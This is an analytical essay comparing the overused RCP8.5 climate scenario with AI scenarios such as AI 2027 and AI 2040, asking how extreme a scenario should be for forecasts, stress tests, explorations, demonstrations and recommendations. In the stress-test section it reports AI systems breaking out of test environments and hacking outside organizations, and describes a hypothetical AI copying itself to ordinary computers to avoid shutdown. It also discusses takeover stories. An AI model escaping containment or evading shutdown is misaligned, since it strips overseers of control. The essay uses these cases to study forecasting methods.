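Climate models need a path of future emissions as an input, and their results are easier to compare if they all use the same few paths. In the early 2010s, scientists settled on four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. The number in each name is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre, which measures how far human greenhouse gases have shifted the Earth's energy balance. RCP8.5 had the highest forcing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, projected that RCP8.5 would warm the world to 4.3 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 °C to 5.4 °C (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, *Factcheck*, 2026).

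RCP8.5 is a baseline scenario, meaning one in which governments do nothing more to limit climate change. Baselines vary widely because they make different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. RCP8.5 was at roughly the 90th percentile of baselines published by 2011. Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out in *On the death of RCP8.5* that other baselines had emissions as low as RCP4.5's. Carbon dioxide emissions tripled by 2100 in RCP8.5, which combined high population growth with a fivefold increase in coal use. People turned coal into vehicle fuel once oil ran short.

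These assumptions seemed less strange at the time. Global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while clean energy was still expensive in most countries. But in 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this scenario, and called such a return to coal "exceptionally unlikely".

### Why modellers liked it

The climate varies a great deal by itself. A modeller who wants to know how emissions affect rainfall in one region has to separate that effect, the signal, from years that would have been wet or dry anyway. The usual method is to run the model several times from slightly different starting conditions and average the results. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so:

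runs needed ∝ (natural variability ÷ signal)²

If a high-emissions pathway changes rainfall twice as much as a moderate one does, modellers need only a quarter as many runs to see the change equally clearly. This saving matters because computing costs limit how many scenarios and runs each modelling centre can complete. Low-emissions pathways resemble each other, so Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, expect modellers to need relatively many runs to tell them apart.

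RCP8.5 also let scientists study a very hot world. Scientific American reported in 2020 that Bob Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, considered it useful because "we would like to know how models simulate a 5C world". Models rarely ran past 2100, so most runs of a slower pathway that reached that temperature in the following century would have ended too early to show it. Much of what scientists learn about a world 3 °C warmer applies whether the world gets that hot in 2070 or 2120, although slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets also depend on the timing.

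This was close to importance sampling, except that the results reached many readers without a correcting weight.

### How it became "business as usual"

Hausfather and colleagues partly blame a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. To an energy modeller, a baseline is any world without new climate policy. "Business as usual" sounds similar, but most people take it to mean what will happen if things go on as they are.

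The mix of scenarios encouraged the mistake. A January 2020 paper on coral reef experiments, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, describes RCP2.6 as ambitious mitigation, RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 as moderate reductions, and RCP8.5 as "business-as-usual". Presented this way, RCP8.5 is the only scenario without climate policy, so a reader looking for the default has only one candidate. Nothing in the list shows that RCP8.5 came from the high end of the possible scenarios without climate policy.

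Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" can also distort a study's results. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, published in 2021, used RCP8.5 as business as usual for South Korea and compared its damage with that under RCP4.5 to estimate what policy could achieve. If the baseline is too high, so is the estimated benefit of the policy. Globally, Hausfather and colleagues put expected warming in 2100 under current policies 1.7 °C below RCP8.5, but only about 0.7 °C below the average baseline. More than half of the apparent progress therefore comes from choosing an extreme scenario as the baseline.

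Some researchers used the high-emissions scenario carefully. *Distribution of economic damages due to climate-driven sea-level rise across European regions*, a 2024 study, explained that it used the scenario to test Europe under severe conditions, not to predict what will happen.

The best count of how much researchers relied on the scenario comes from its critics. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, found that RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, made up roughly half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on the impacts of climate change. An even split among the four RCPs would have given RCP8.5 a quarter. CEI, a think tank critical of climate regulation, gives a much looser estimate in *RCP8.5*, saying that "tens of thousands" of studies relied on the two scenarios.

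### The argument of 2020

In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. A fivefold increase in coal use was becoming less plausible every year, they said, because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. Hausfather and Ritchie had already estimated in 2019 that business as usual meant about 3 °C of warming, not 4 °C or 5 °C. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that dropping the term "business-as-usual" was fine with him "but just not very substantive".

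That August, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Woodwell Climate's summary, *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and the pathway was also the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. The three argued that most planners care more about the next thirty years than about 2100, so "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it". ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming* reports that they expected human emissions alone to fall between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 from 2030 to 2050, but that feedbacks the models left out, such as carbon from thawing permafrost, would bring the total closer to RCP8.5.

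A scenario can match total emissions to within 1% when it is already going wrong. Suppose a scenario has emissions growing by 2% a year from 40 billion tonnes. Real emissions do the same for ten years, then stay flat for five. The real total is then only 2% below the scenario's, because the two were identical for the first ten years, but emissions in the last year are 9% below. Someone planning sea walls for 2035 might reasonably look at the total, but someone estimating the temperature in 2100 should pay more attention to the growth rate.

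Later data favoured Hausfather and Peters. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s but have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

### The complaint that severe warming gets too little study

While some researchers were trying to reduce the use of RCP8.5, others argued that their field neglected the worst outcomes. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or human extinction "dangerously underexplored". They cited text-mining studies, which search large numbers of documents automatically. One found that IPCC reports gave warming of 3 °C or more too little coverage for its likelihood, and another found that the reports' focus had shifted toward 2 °C and below. Kemp and colleagues attributed this partly to the Paris Agreement, which drew attention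 to 1.5 °C and 2 °C, and partly to a culture in which climate scientists avoid sounding alarmist.

Their argument for studying the worst cases resembles the defence of extreme AI scenarios. Even if we knew future emissions exactly, we could not be sure how hot the world would get. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere warms the planet by 3 °C, but there is an 18% chance that the figure is above 4.5 °C. Governments also have to know how bad things could become before they can judge a desperate measure, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Spraying could improve the median outcome but make the worst outcomes worse, because temperatures would jump if it were interrupted.

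Burgess and colleagues agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but cited their count of scenario mentions to deny that scientists were neglecting them. They warned that calls for still more emphasis on implausible catastrophes "risk crowding out a needed focus on more plausible futures". They also objected to one of the scenarios behind Kemp and colleagues' maps, which show about 2 billion people living in extreme heat by 2070, compared with 30 million today. That scenario, SSP3-7.0, assumes no climate policy and a world that still depends heavily on coal in 2100.

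Burgess and colleagues also gave examples of harm from apocalyptic predictions. Forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilization and to China's one-child policy. The researchers also suggested that catastrophism may be hurting young people's mental health, citing a survey in which 45% of young people said thoughts of climate change affected their daily lives. But the survey doesn't show how much of this effect comes from extreme scenarios and how much from ordinary news about heat and floods. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, supported the proposed research but shared the worry that it could cause hopelessness and inaction.

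In *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the "Climate Endgame" team argued that counting emissions scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. An emissions scenario describes only what people put into the atmosphere. Whether that leads to disaster also depends on how the Earth responds, what damage follows, how fragile societies are and how people react. They argued that if each of these five layers had a 99% chance of not causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). The 99% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a bad outcome in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it took bad outcomes in at least two layers, the same figures would give about 0.1%.

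Both complaints can be true, because the two sides counted different things. A laboratory study that puts corals in water as warm as it would be in 2100 under RCP8.5 adds to Burgess and colleagues' count of extreme scenarios, but it doesn't show how a famine might bring down a government. Climate research could therefore use an extreme input too often and still study extreme consequences too little. The same may be true of AI scenarios, which can end in extinction without describing how an electricity grid or a parliament would function in the months before.

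The two sides also differed on what counts as extreme. Kemp and colleagues set the threshold for "extreme climate change" at 3 °C by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues give a median of 2.8 °C and a 5–95% range of 2.1 °C to 3.7 °C for a pathway based on current policies, so warming that meets Kemp and colleagues' definition would not be unusual on that pathway.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

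Climate researchers had disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios since well before RCP8.5. In 2000 the IPCC published forty emissions scenarios and gave none of them a probability. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that readers would then supply their own. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing dangerous warming needs some idea of how likely that warming is, and Schneider thought experts' rough estimates were better than whatever officials would assume without them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that such probabilities would not be meaningful. Scientists can estimate the chance of a flood from records of earlier floods, but they have no comparable record for estimating how likely people are to choose coal during the twenty-first century.

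The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction about readers. Someone who treated the four pathways as equally likely would have given RCP8.5 a 25% chance, and someone who took it for business as usual would have given it a much higher one. Experiments with weather forecasts also suggest that people decide better when they see a probability. But the history of RCP8.5 also supports Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choices, because anyone estimating its probability in 2011 would have had to guess how far subsidies and Chinese investment would bring down the price of solar power. Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future".

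Researchers have since tried to estimate the missing probabilities. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) compares the standard scenarios with probabilistic projections. In these projections, the chance that emissions in 2100 would exceed those in SSP5-8.5 was well below 1%.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still decided against giving probabilities for the new scenarios, because they think such estimates depend on subjective judgments that few of their colleagues share. Instead, they described likelihood in words. Every scenario has to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. Readers who know this are unlikely to mistake the highest scenario for the central one, but it doesn't help them decide how much to spend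 on a sea wall.

Scientists already give probabilities for the part of the problem that depends on physics. Hausfather and colleagues, for example, take emissions under current policies as given and put the chance of 4 °C or more at about 2%. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts similarly assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Separating human decisions from the rest of the problem is harder for AI, because the speed of progress itself depends on what companies decide to spend and build.

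### What replaced it

The new scenarios are for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which coordinates experiments at dozens of modelling centres. Work began at a meeting in Reading in June 2023. An advisory group of about 80 people commented on a draft, two rounds of public review followed, and the final paper came out in April 2026. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) reports that the designers released the underlying emissions data on 1 September.

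The highest of the seven scenarios, called High, has emissions "as high as plausible" in a world where governments abandon their present climate policies and the growth of renewable energy slows substantially. Van Vuuren and colleagues ruled out anything like SSP5-8.5 because renewable energy had become cheap, climate policies had emerged and emissions had grown more slowly.

| Highest scenario | Introduced | Warming by the end of the century | Range |
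|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.3 °C | 3.2–5.4 °C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.4 °C | 3.3–5.7 °C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3 °C | 2.5–4.4 °C |

(The first two rows are averages for 2081–2100 and the third is for 2100. The ranges cover different probabilities, so they are only roughly comparable.)

According to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026), the top of the range had not come down in any previous generation of scenarios. The lowest scenario also changed, and its warming now peaks at about 1.7 °C because the world did not cut emissions soon enough to stay near 1.5 °C.

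The set also makes the old mistake harder to repeat because, according to the forum post *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, it has no baseline without climate policy. A reader looking for business as usual will probably choose the Medium scenario, which continues current policies and is much closer to what most people mean by the phrase. Pielke, a co-author of the reply to "Climate Endgame", notes that High is an exploratory scenario and not a reference for comparing others.

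A lower top scenario doesn't rule out extreme heat. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that warming could still easily exceed 4 °C if the climate is more sensitive or natural feedbacks are stronger than expected. By 2150, warming in the High scenario reaches about the same level as in the old RCP8.5. PBL's *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026) advises Dutch planners to keep using the existing national scenarios, because both ends of their range remain possible.

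Some people outside the field took the change as an admission of error. In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had not said this, and it does not create or own the scenarios. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, replied that researchers had planned the update for years and that each round of modelling gets a new set of scenarios. In August the administration proposed removing most references to the highest scenarios from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, which much American climate planning relies on. *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026) called the proposal a serious mistake.

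An executive order from May 2025 said that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". Hausfather and Peters had already made almost the same point in *Nature*. Mislabelling the scenario as likely thus gave opponents of climate policy a partly correct criticism. They might well have attacked the research anyway, so nobody can say how much harm the label did.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

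*AI 2027* resembles RCP8.5 most closely in how people have read it. Many readers took each scenario for the expected course of events, although RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of baselines and Scott Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an 80th percentile fast scenario. RCP8.5's creators deserve less of the blame than *AI 2027*'s, because Kokotajlo and colleagues called their story a best guess, whereas Detlef van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was always a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

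Comparing *AI 2027* to RCP8.5 makes a good argument about labels but a weak one about probability. Real emissions diverged from RCP8.5 after it was published, whereas forecasters moved closer to *AI 2027* in response to evidence from 2026. Even Ege Erdil's sceptical estimate of a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more than twenty times the 2024 study's estimate of the chance that emissions would exceed SSP5-8.5.

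Climate researchers could also tell more easily when a scenario had gone wrong. Countries burn a measurable amount of coal each year, and Peters and his colleague Robbie Andrew have regularly updated a chart that compares emissions with the four pathways. AI progress has no such agreed measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo had to average many indicators to grade their own scenario, and METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic depended heavily on the method used. Even with good data, nine years passed between the publication of RCP8.5 and the *Nature* article, and another six before the new set of scenarios replaced RCP8.5's successor. A correction that slow would come too late for *AI 2027*, whose story ends by 2030.

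Because climate scientists share an agreed set of scenarios, one group can make sure the set includes a middle scenario, and if it drops a scenario, most modelling centres will stop running it. No group does either job for AI. The Centre for Future Generations covered slow and fast futures in its own collection, but it can't decide what anyone else writes, and only the people who wrote *AI 2027* can update it. However, a mistake about one scenario in an agreed set spreads to everyone who uses it. Thousands of researchers who had never studied coal reserves used RCP8.5 because it was the standard choice. Independent AI authors make their own assumptions, but a mistake in the most widely read scenario could spread just as far.

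A warning can also prevent what it describes if people act on it. If AI companies slow down in 2027, partly because *AI 2027* alarmed them, superintelligence will not arrive when the story says it does, and some people will call the story alarmist. Climate researchers could answer a similar charge with the estimate that policy and technology had prevented about 0.7 °C of warming. They could make that estimate because they had a large collection of published baselines to compare with current policies. AI researchers have no comparable collection, so it would be much harder for them to tell how much of a delay came from caution and how much from a forecast that was too fast.

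## How does the answer change with what the scenario is for?

How extreme an AI scenario should be depends on what it is for. The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 worked well as an input to climate experiments but badly as a description of what to expect, and an extreme AI scenario can likewise suit one use and not another.

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by the question a user wants to answer. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a particular target. They note that the military planner Herman Kahn would have refused to call a prediction a scenario. They also divide each type into two subtypes, which are listed by FoAM, an arts and research network. One is the "what if" scenario, which predicts what would follow from a specified event.

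AI scenarios have at least five uses. Forecasts concern what will happen, and recommendations concern what should happen. Stress tests, explorations and demonstrations that something is possible all concern what can happen, but they differ greatly in how extreme they need to be.

### Forecasts

A set of forecasts should give each future attention in proportion to its probability. A single story can't do that, so its author has to pick one date. The invented forecaster from the first section had a mode of 2027 and a median of 2031. A story set in 2027 has a 15% chance of getting the year right, compared with 5% for a story set in 2031. But the 2031 story would be about 1.2 years closer to the true date on average, counting "never" as a very late date. The mode is better for someone who gains only from an exact hit, such as a gambler betting on the year. Most people who plan for AI lose more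 the further the story's date is from the true one, so the median suits them better.

The way the team wrote *AI 2027* also favoured an early date. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story was "our best guess at each moment" of how events would continue. Suppose a technology needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance of taking 6 months and a 30% chance of taking 18. An author who writes the most likely outcome of each step will never include a delay, so the story will end after 30 months. But the chance of no delays is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the median total time is 42 months. Lifland's point that this method leaves out strange events also applies to ordinary delays.

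According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, meaning he gave about even odds of events going that fast or faster. By the time they finished, his median was 2028, and the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035.

Keeping 2027 was defensible for a single story. Alexander called it an 80th percentile fast scenario, which puts the date at about the 20th percentile, early but not extreme. The choice was harder to defend given the claim to aim for predictive accuracy, because every author's median was later and the main text didn't mention this. The authors' forecasts moved back toward 2027 during 2026, but that doesn't vindicate the choice, because nobody had the evidence for that shift in April 2025.

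The AI Futures Project has since begun to vary the dates in its stories. In its second scenario, AI 2040, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 if governments did nothing. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group wanted different default arrival years because it was uncertain, and that 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Two stories with default years of 2027 and 2030 still cover only a small part of a forecast as wide as Lifland's.

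### Stress tests

A stress test checks whether a plan or institution survives a severe but possible situation. The author looks for severity, but needs a limit, because some situation will defeat any plan. (No AI policy would survive a large enough asteroid.) In 2009 Thomas Breuer and colleagues proposed a precise way for banks to set the limit:

1. Use past data to estimate the expected value of each risk factor, such as house prices or unemployment, along with how much it varies and how closely it moves with the others.
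2. Measure how far each possible situation is from the expected one.
3. Choose a maximum distance and search every situation within it for the one where the bank loses most.

They measure distance with this formula:

d = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here r lists the risk factors in the situation, μ lists their expected values, and the covariance matrix Σ shows how much the factors vary and move together. With one factor, d is how many standard deviations that factor is from its expected value.

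Suppose a bank loses £3 million for each 1% fall in house prices and £10 million for each extra percentage point of unemployment. The standard deviation is 10% for house prices and 2 percentage points for unemployment. The correlation between falling prices and rising unemployment is 0.5. The table shows both changes relative to their expected values.

| Situation | Fall in house prices | Rise in unemployment | Distance | Loss |
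|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case within a distance of 3 | 27.5% | 4.8 points | 3.0 | £131 million |
| Same fall, no rise in unemployment | 27.5% | 0 | 3.2 | £83 million |
| Same fall, usual rise in unemployment | 27.5% | 2.8 points | 2.8 | £110 million |

The situation with no rise in unemployment costs the bank least, but it's the least plausible of the three, because unemployment usually rises when house prices fall that far. So when a scenario specifies only some factors, Breuer and colleagues give the rest the values people would expect in those circumstances. Writers of AI scenarios can use the same rule. A story in which superintelligence arrives in 2028 but the economy stays the same is less plausible than one in which much else has changed.

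The full method won't work for AI, because nobody has the data to calculate the distance. Banks have decades of house prices, but nobody has observed even one AI takeoff, and it would take many to learn whether fast ones tend to produce misaligned AI. In the earlier example of four safeguards, the chance that all of them failed was about 6% if the failures were independent and 26% if they were linked. A tester who ignored anything less likely than one in ten would include that disaster only if they assumed the failures were linked.

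Forecasts can sometimes replace the missing data. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive by June 2027. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a one-in-ten chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. The milestones differ, but a government testing its plans against a one-in-ten early date could have taken 2027 from any of these forecasts. The date in *AI 2027* is therefore easier to defend as a stress test than as a central forecast made in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland would choose very different dates to test a plan against late arrival, because Kokotajlo's 80% range ended in 2030 and Lifland's in 2070.

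Testers can draw on precedents for how a misaligned AI might behave. In the Lawfare interview, Kevin Frazier recalled that in July 2026 AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organizations. Such an escape is clearly a plausible start to a stress test, though what the AI does next in the test may not be plausible.

Testers can also work backwards, an approach banks call a reverse stress test. They assume the plan has failed and ask what would be enough to cause the failure. For the system that shuts down data centres, one answer is an AI that copies itself to ordinary computers before anyone notices. Experts still have to judge how plausible that is, but they can concentrate on that one question.

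The worst case also depends on what the test is for. A pension fund with a third of its money in AI companies might do well in the early months of a takeoff and lose badly in a stall like Plateau. If every stress test uses a takeoff scenario, the tests will miss that loss.

### Explorations

A set of scenarios meant for exploration should cover the range, so that every plausible future is fairly similar to at least one of them. Suppose any arrival date from 2027 to 2047 seems plausible. Five scenarios set in 2029, 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045 would put every date within two years of a scenario. If all five were set by 2030, an arrival in 2047 would be at least 17 years from the nearest one. Once a date is plausible enough to include, its exact probability doesn't matter.

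A good exploration therefore needs extremes at both ends and something in between. Özcan and colleagues intend their five scenarios to help with decisions under deep uncertainty, and the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has a similar aim. The office developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and released a new one in June 2026. Explorations of AI need updating like this because a set that covered the plausible futures in 2023 could easily miss some that are plausible three years later.

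A small group of experts can miss possibilities because its members share the same assumptions. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) instead collected scenarios from 119 people in the European Union, including news consumers, technology developers and professional content creators. Each wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI might affect news in five years. The researchers offered an extra £2 for the top 10% of stories, judged on whether they were creative, specific, believable and plausible.

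However, adding more writers can't correct for a one-sided question. Kieslich and colleagues asked only for risks and negative impacts, which suited their purpose. Their collection can show the variety of harms people imagine, but not whether people expect more harm than good.

### Showing that something can happen

If someone says that an AI could never take over, one coherent story of how it might do so is enough to answer them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell such a story, about an AI called Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose the story's premise because it was "plausible and easy to write". They set it as early as possible for the same reason, although they were unsure when such events might happen. They expect the real future to be full of odd details that would make a story hard to believe,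 so they call theirs "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

This is a good defence if the story is meant to show that a takeover is possible. Each step then has to be possible given the steps before it, but the steps don't have to be likely and the date doesn't have to be right. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Sable has many options and that the story follows one of them arbitrarily, so to refute it a critic would have to find a step that couldn't happen and show that nothing else could take its place.

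The claim in the book's title is much stronger, however, and one story can't establish it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost every path has the same ending, and say that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one. That depends on how we choose the stories. If we could draw ten futures at random and all ten ended in ruin, we could be fairly confident that at least 74% of futures do, because a smaller share would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But ten stories by authors looking for routes to ruin are very weak evidence about the share, since other authors could write ten about routes to safety.

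Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write optimistic stories, which they expect to require an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. They acknowledge that their own case depends on their arguments about alignment and power, not on the details of their story.

A scenario can show that catastrophe is possible without a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other ways their story could have started. In one, progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm. In another, AI spreads gradually through the economy, and people patch its faults as they appear, until one day the AIs can shut humans out. A scenario based on either would add more than another story of sudden takeover in 2027.

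### Recommendations

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what its authors want governments to do. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They inspect each other's data centres, make almost all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this plan, Plan A, "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it also predicts what would happen if governments carried the plan out. Those predictions are a "what if" forecast in Börjeson and colleagues' sense.

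A recommended plan need not be likely, just as a doctor can tell a smoker to quit without predicting that the smoker will. Hamamoto reports how likely five of the authors thought each plan was, and how well Eli Lifland, one of the five, thought each would turn out if the government attempted it from early 2029.

| Plan | Description | Chance of happening | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
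|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together and verify it | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI work and spends its lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | US regulation slows American companies | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

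Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". The broader description may explain the higher figures, but by early August, according to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had also revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. On either set of figures, the authors recommend something they think probably won't happen.

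Lifland's estimates show why that can make sense. He puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D, so a campaign that moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance by 0.47 points. Moving a point from Plan D to Plan C+ would add only 0.20. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore better unless the same effort could move at least 2.35 times as much probability to Plan C+. It easily could, because American regulation doesn't need China's consent. Lifland isn't confident in the exact estimates, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

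A scenario meant as a recommendation should describe an outcome that is better than its rivals, is possible, and can be made more likely by what people do. When the AI Futures Project launched Plan A, it called the scenario "plausible enough to aim for". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls it a wish list and says that Kokotajlo means it as a floor. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, voters can ask whether the proposal would lead to anything as good as Plan A.

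The AI Futures Project also wrote the story to test the plan. In this method, which it calls "scenario scrutiny", the writer tries to describe in plausible detail how a policy succeeds. The group thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test, because the writer discovers that the policy is less likely to work, or has worse side effects, than it seemed. To describe how the system for shutting down data centres succeeds, for example, the writer has to decide who notices the danger, who can lawfully give the order, and what happens to a hospital whose records are on the same machines, all of which a one-page proposal can leave out.

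An author can make a bad plan succeed by having everyone in the story cooperate, so the method needs rules about how people behave. Alexander explains that in Plan A, America makes only good choices, but other countries follow their own interests and obstruct America when they have reason to. The AI Futures Project wrote in comments on its blog that it counts against a plan, though not decisively, if a major actor would have to act against its incentives. A reader objected that governments often act against their incentives, citing President Trump's tariffs. If so, a plan could fail even if it suits everyone's interests.

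Work on AI 2040 has already led Kokotajlo to reconsider part of the plan. He told Lawfare that he might regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He thought serious regulation at home would probably be easier to achieve, and would make the deal more likely.

Outsiders may be better at finding a plan's worst faults. According to Hamamoto, under Plan A China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where each country's rival can reach them. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the computing power, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this is too fragile, because the United States is ahead and could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before it lost the data centres. The deal would therefore last only as long as both governments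 believed a fast intelligence explosion was too dangerous, and a new president might disagree.

Other critics object to the scenario's optimism. A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticize AI 2040 called it an optimistic forecast, something between a forecast and a recommendation. Readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included only because nothing better seemed realistic. For example, people in the story hand control to AIs in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a science. The authors may want it to happen that quickly, or they may think a longer delay is politically impossible. Presenting a fast handover as the best available outcome could make a slower one look naive.

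Alexander's post supports this criticism. He writes that the intelligence explosion comes soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should give them until then. Someone who read only the story could easily mistake the early explosion for part of the recommendation. Labeling each major event as a recommendation, a prediction or a plot device could prevent this.

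Hamamoto reports a different complaint from James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In the story, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and Pethokoukis doubted that this could happen outside "science fantasy". Critics can reasonably ask how likely the economic effects would be if governments adopted the plan, because the authors offer those effects as predictions and not just as wishes.

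### When one scenario has several purposes

Many scenarios serve more than one purpose. Börjeson and colleagues note that a single study can contain several types of scenario, and van Notten (2003) reports that hybrids are common. The foreword to *AI 2027* describes it as a forecast and compares it to a war game. It is also a demonstration, since Lifland told AXRP that he wanted to show what a takeover would look like.

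In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project reused the comparison with a war over Taiwan. It fits better there than in *AI 2027*, because officers play out such a war partly to learn how their plans might fail, and only *AI 2040* recommends a plan to test.

A scenario can serve several purposes if the same story suits them all. An author who thinks a takeover in 2027 is likely can use one story about it as both a forecast and a stress test. If the author's median estimate for a takeover is 2031, the two purposes conflict, because a stress test of early arrival should be set well before the median.

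Mixing purposes also makes it easy to excuse mistakes. If four of a scenario's ten predictions come true, the author can count those as successful forecasts and say the other six were only illustrations. This method would give the scenario a perfect record however many predictions failed.

To prevent this, authors can say in advance which standard applies to each part. Lifland and Kokotajlo did something similar when they graded the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* and reported the misses. Kokotajlo and colleagues had also told readers the story was much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where they could extend existing trends, than afterwards. They could also have said that the dates of the leak and the committee's vote were illustrative.

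### Readers who never see the purpose

Critics can use a scenario's stated purpose to decide how to judge it, but the statement can't affect people who never see it. Many people learn of a scenario through a headline or a friend's summary. Börjeson and colleagues count anyone a scenario is directed at as a user, even someone who never asked for it.

Semafor, for example, wrote that the AI Futures Project had issued a "gloomy prediction" in which humanity doesn't survive if AI progress continues unchecked. That leaves out the slowdown ending. But the reporter's use of "prediction" is understandable, because the front page of AI 2040 also says that *AI 2027* "predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

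Authors can't be responsible for every misreading, because some people will misunderstand any text and few would read a story with a caveat in every sentence. A reasonable rule is that authors are responsible for a misreading if they could have expected it and easily prevented it.

By this rule, Kokotajlo and colleagues bear some responsibility for readers who took 2027 as a firm date. They put the year in the title, and adding a sentence about their medians near the top would have taken almost no effort. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader accused Kokotajlo of having told everyone that they had a year left, or maybe two. He called this uncharitable, because the group had always given a spread of dates. The reader replied that many other people had the same impression, and suggested a front-page tracker of how the forecast was changing. Kokotajlo was right about what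 the group had written, but the reader had identified a problem the group could easily have foreseen.

The size of the intended audience matters too. Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that the group's first priority was to be correct and its second was to explain its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. An author who hopes for that many readers should expect a lot of them to skip the footnotes, while someone writing a technical report for twenty officials can assume they will read it more carefully.

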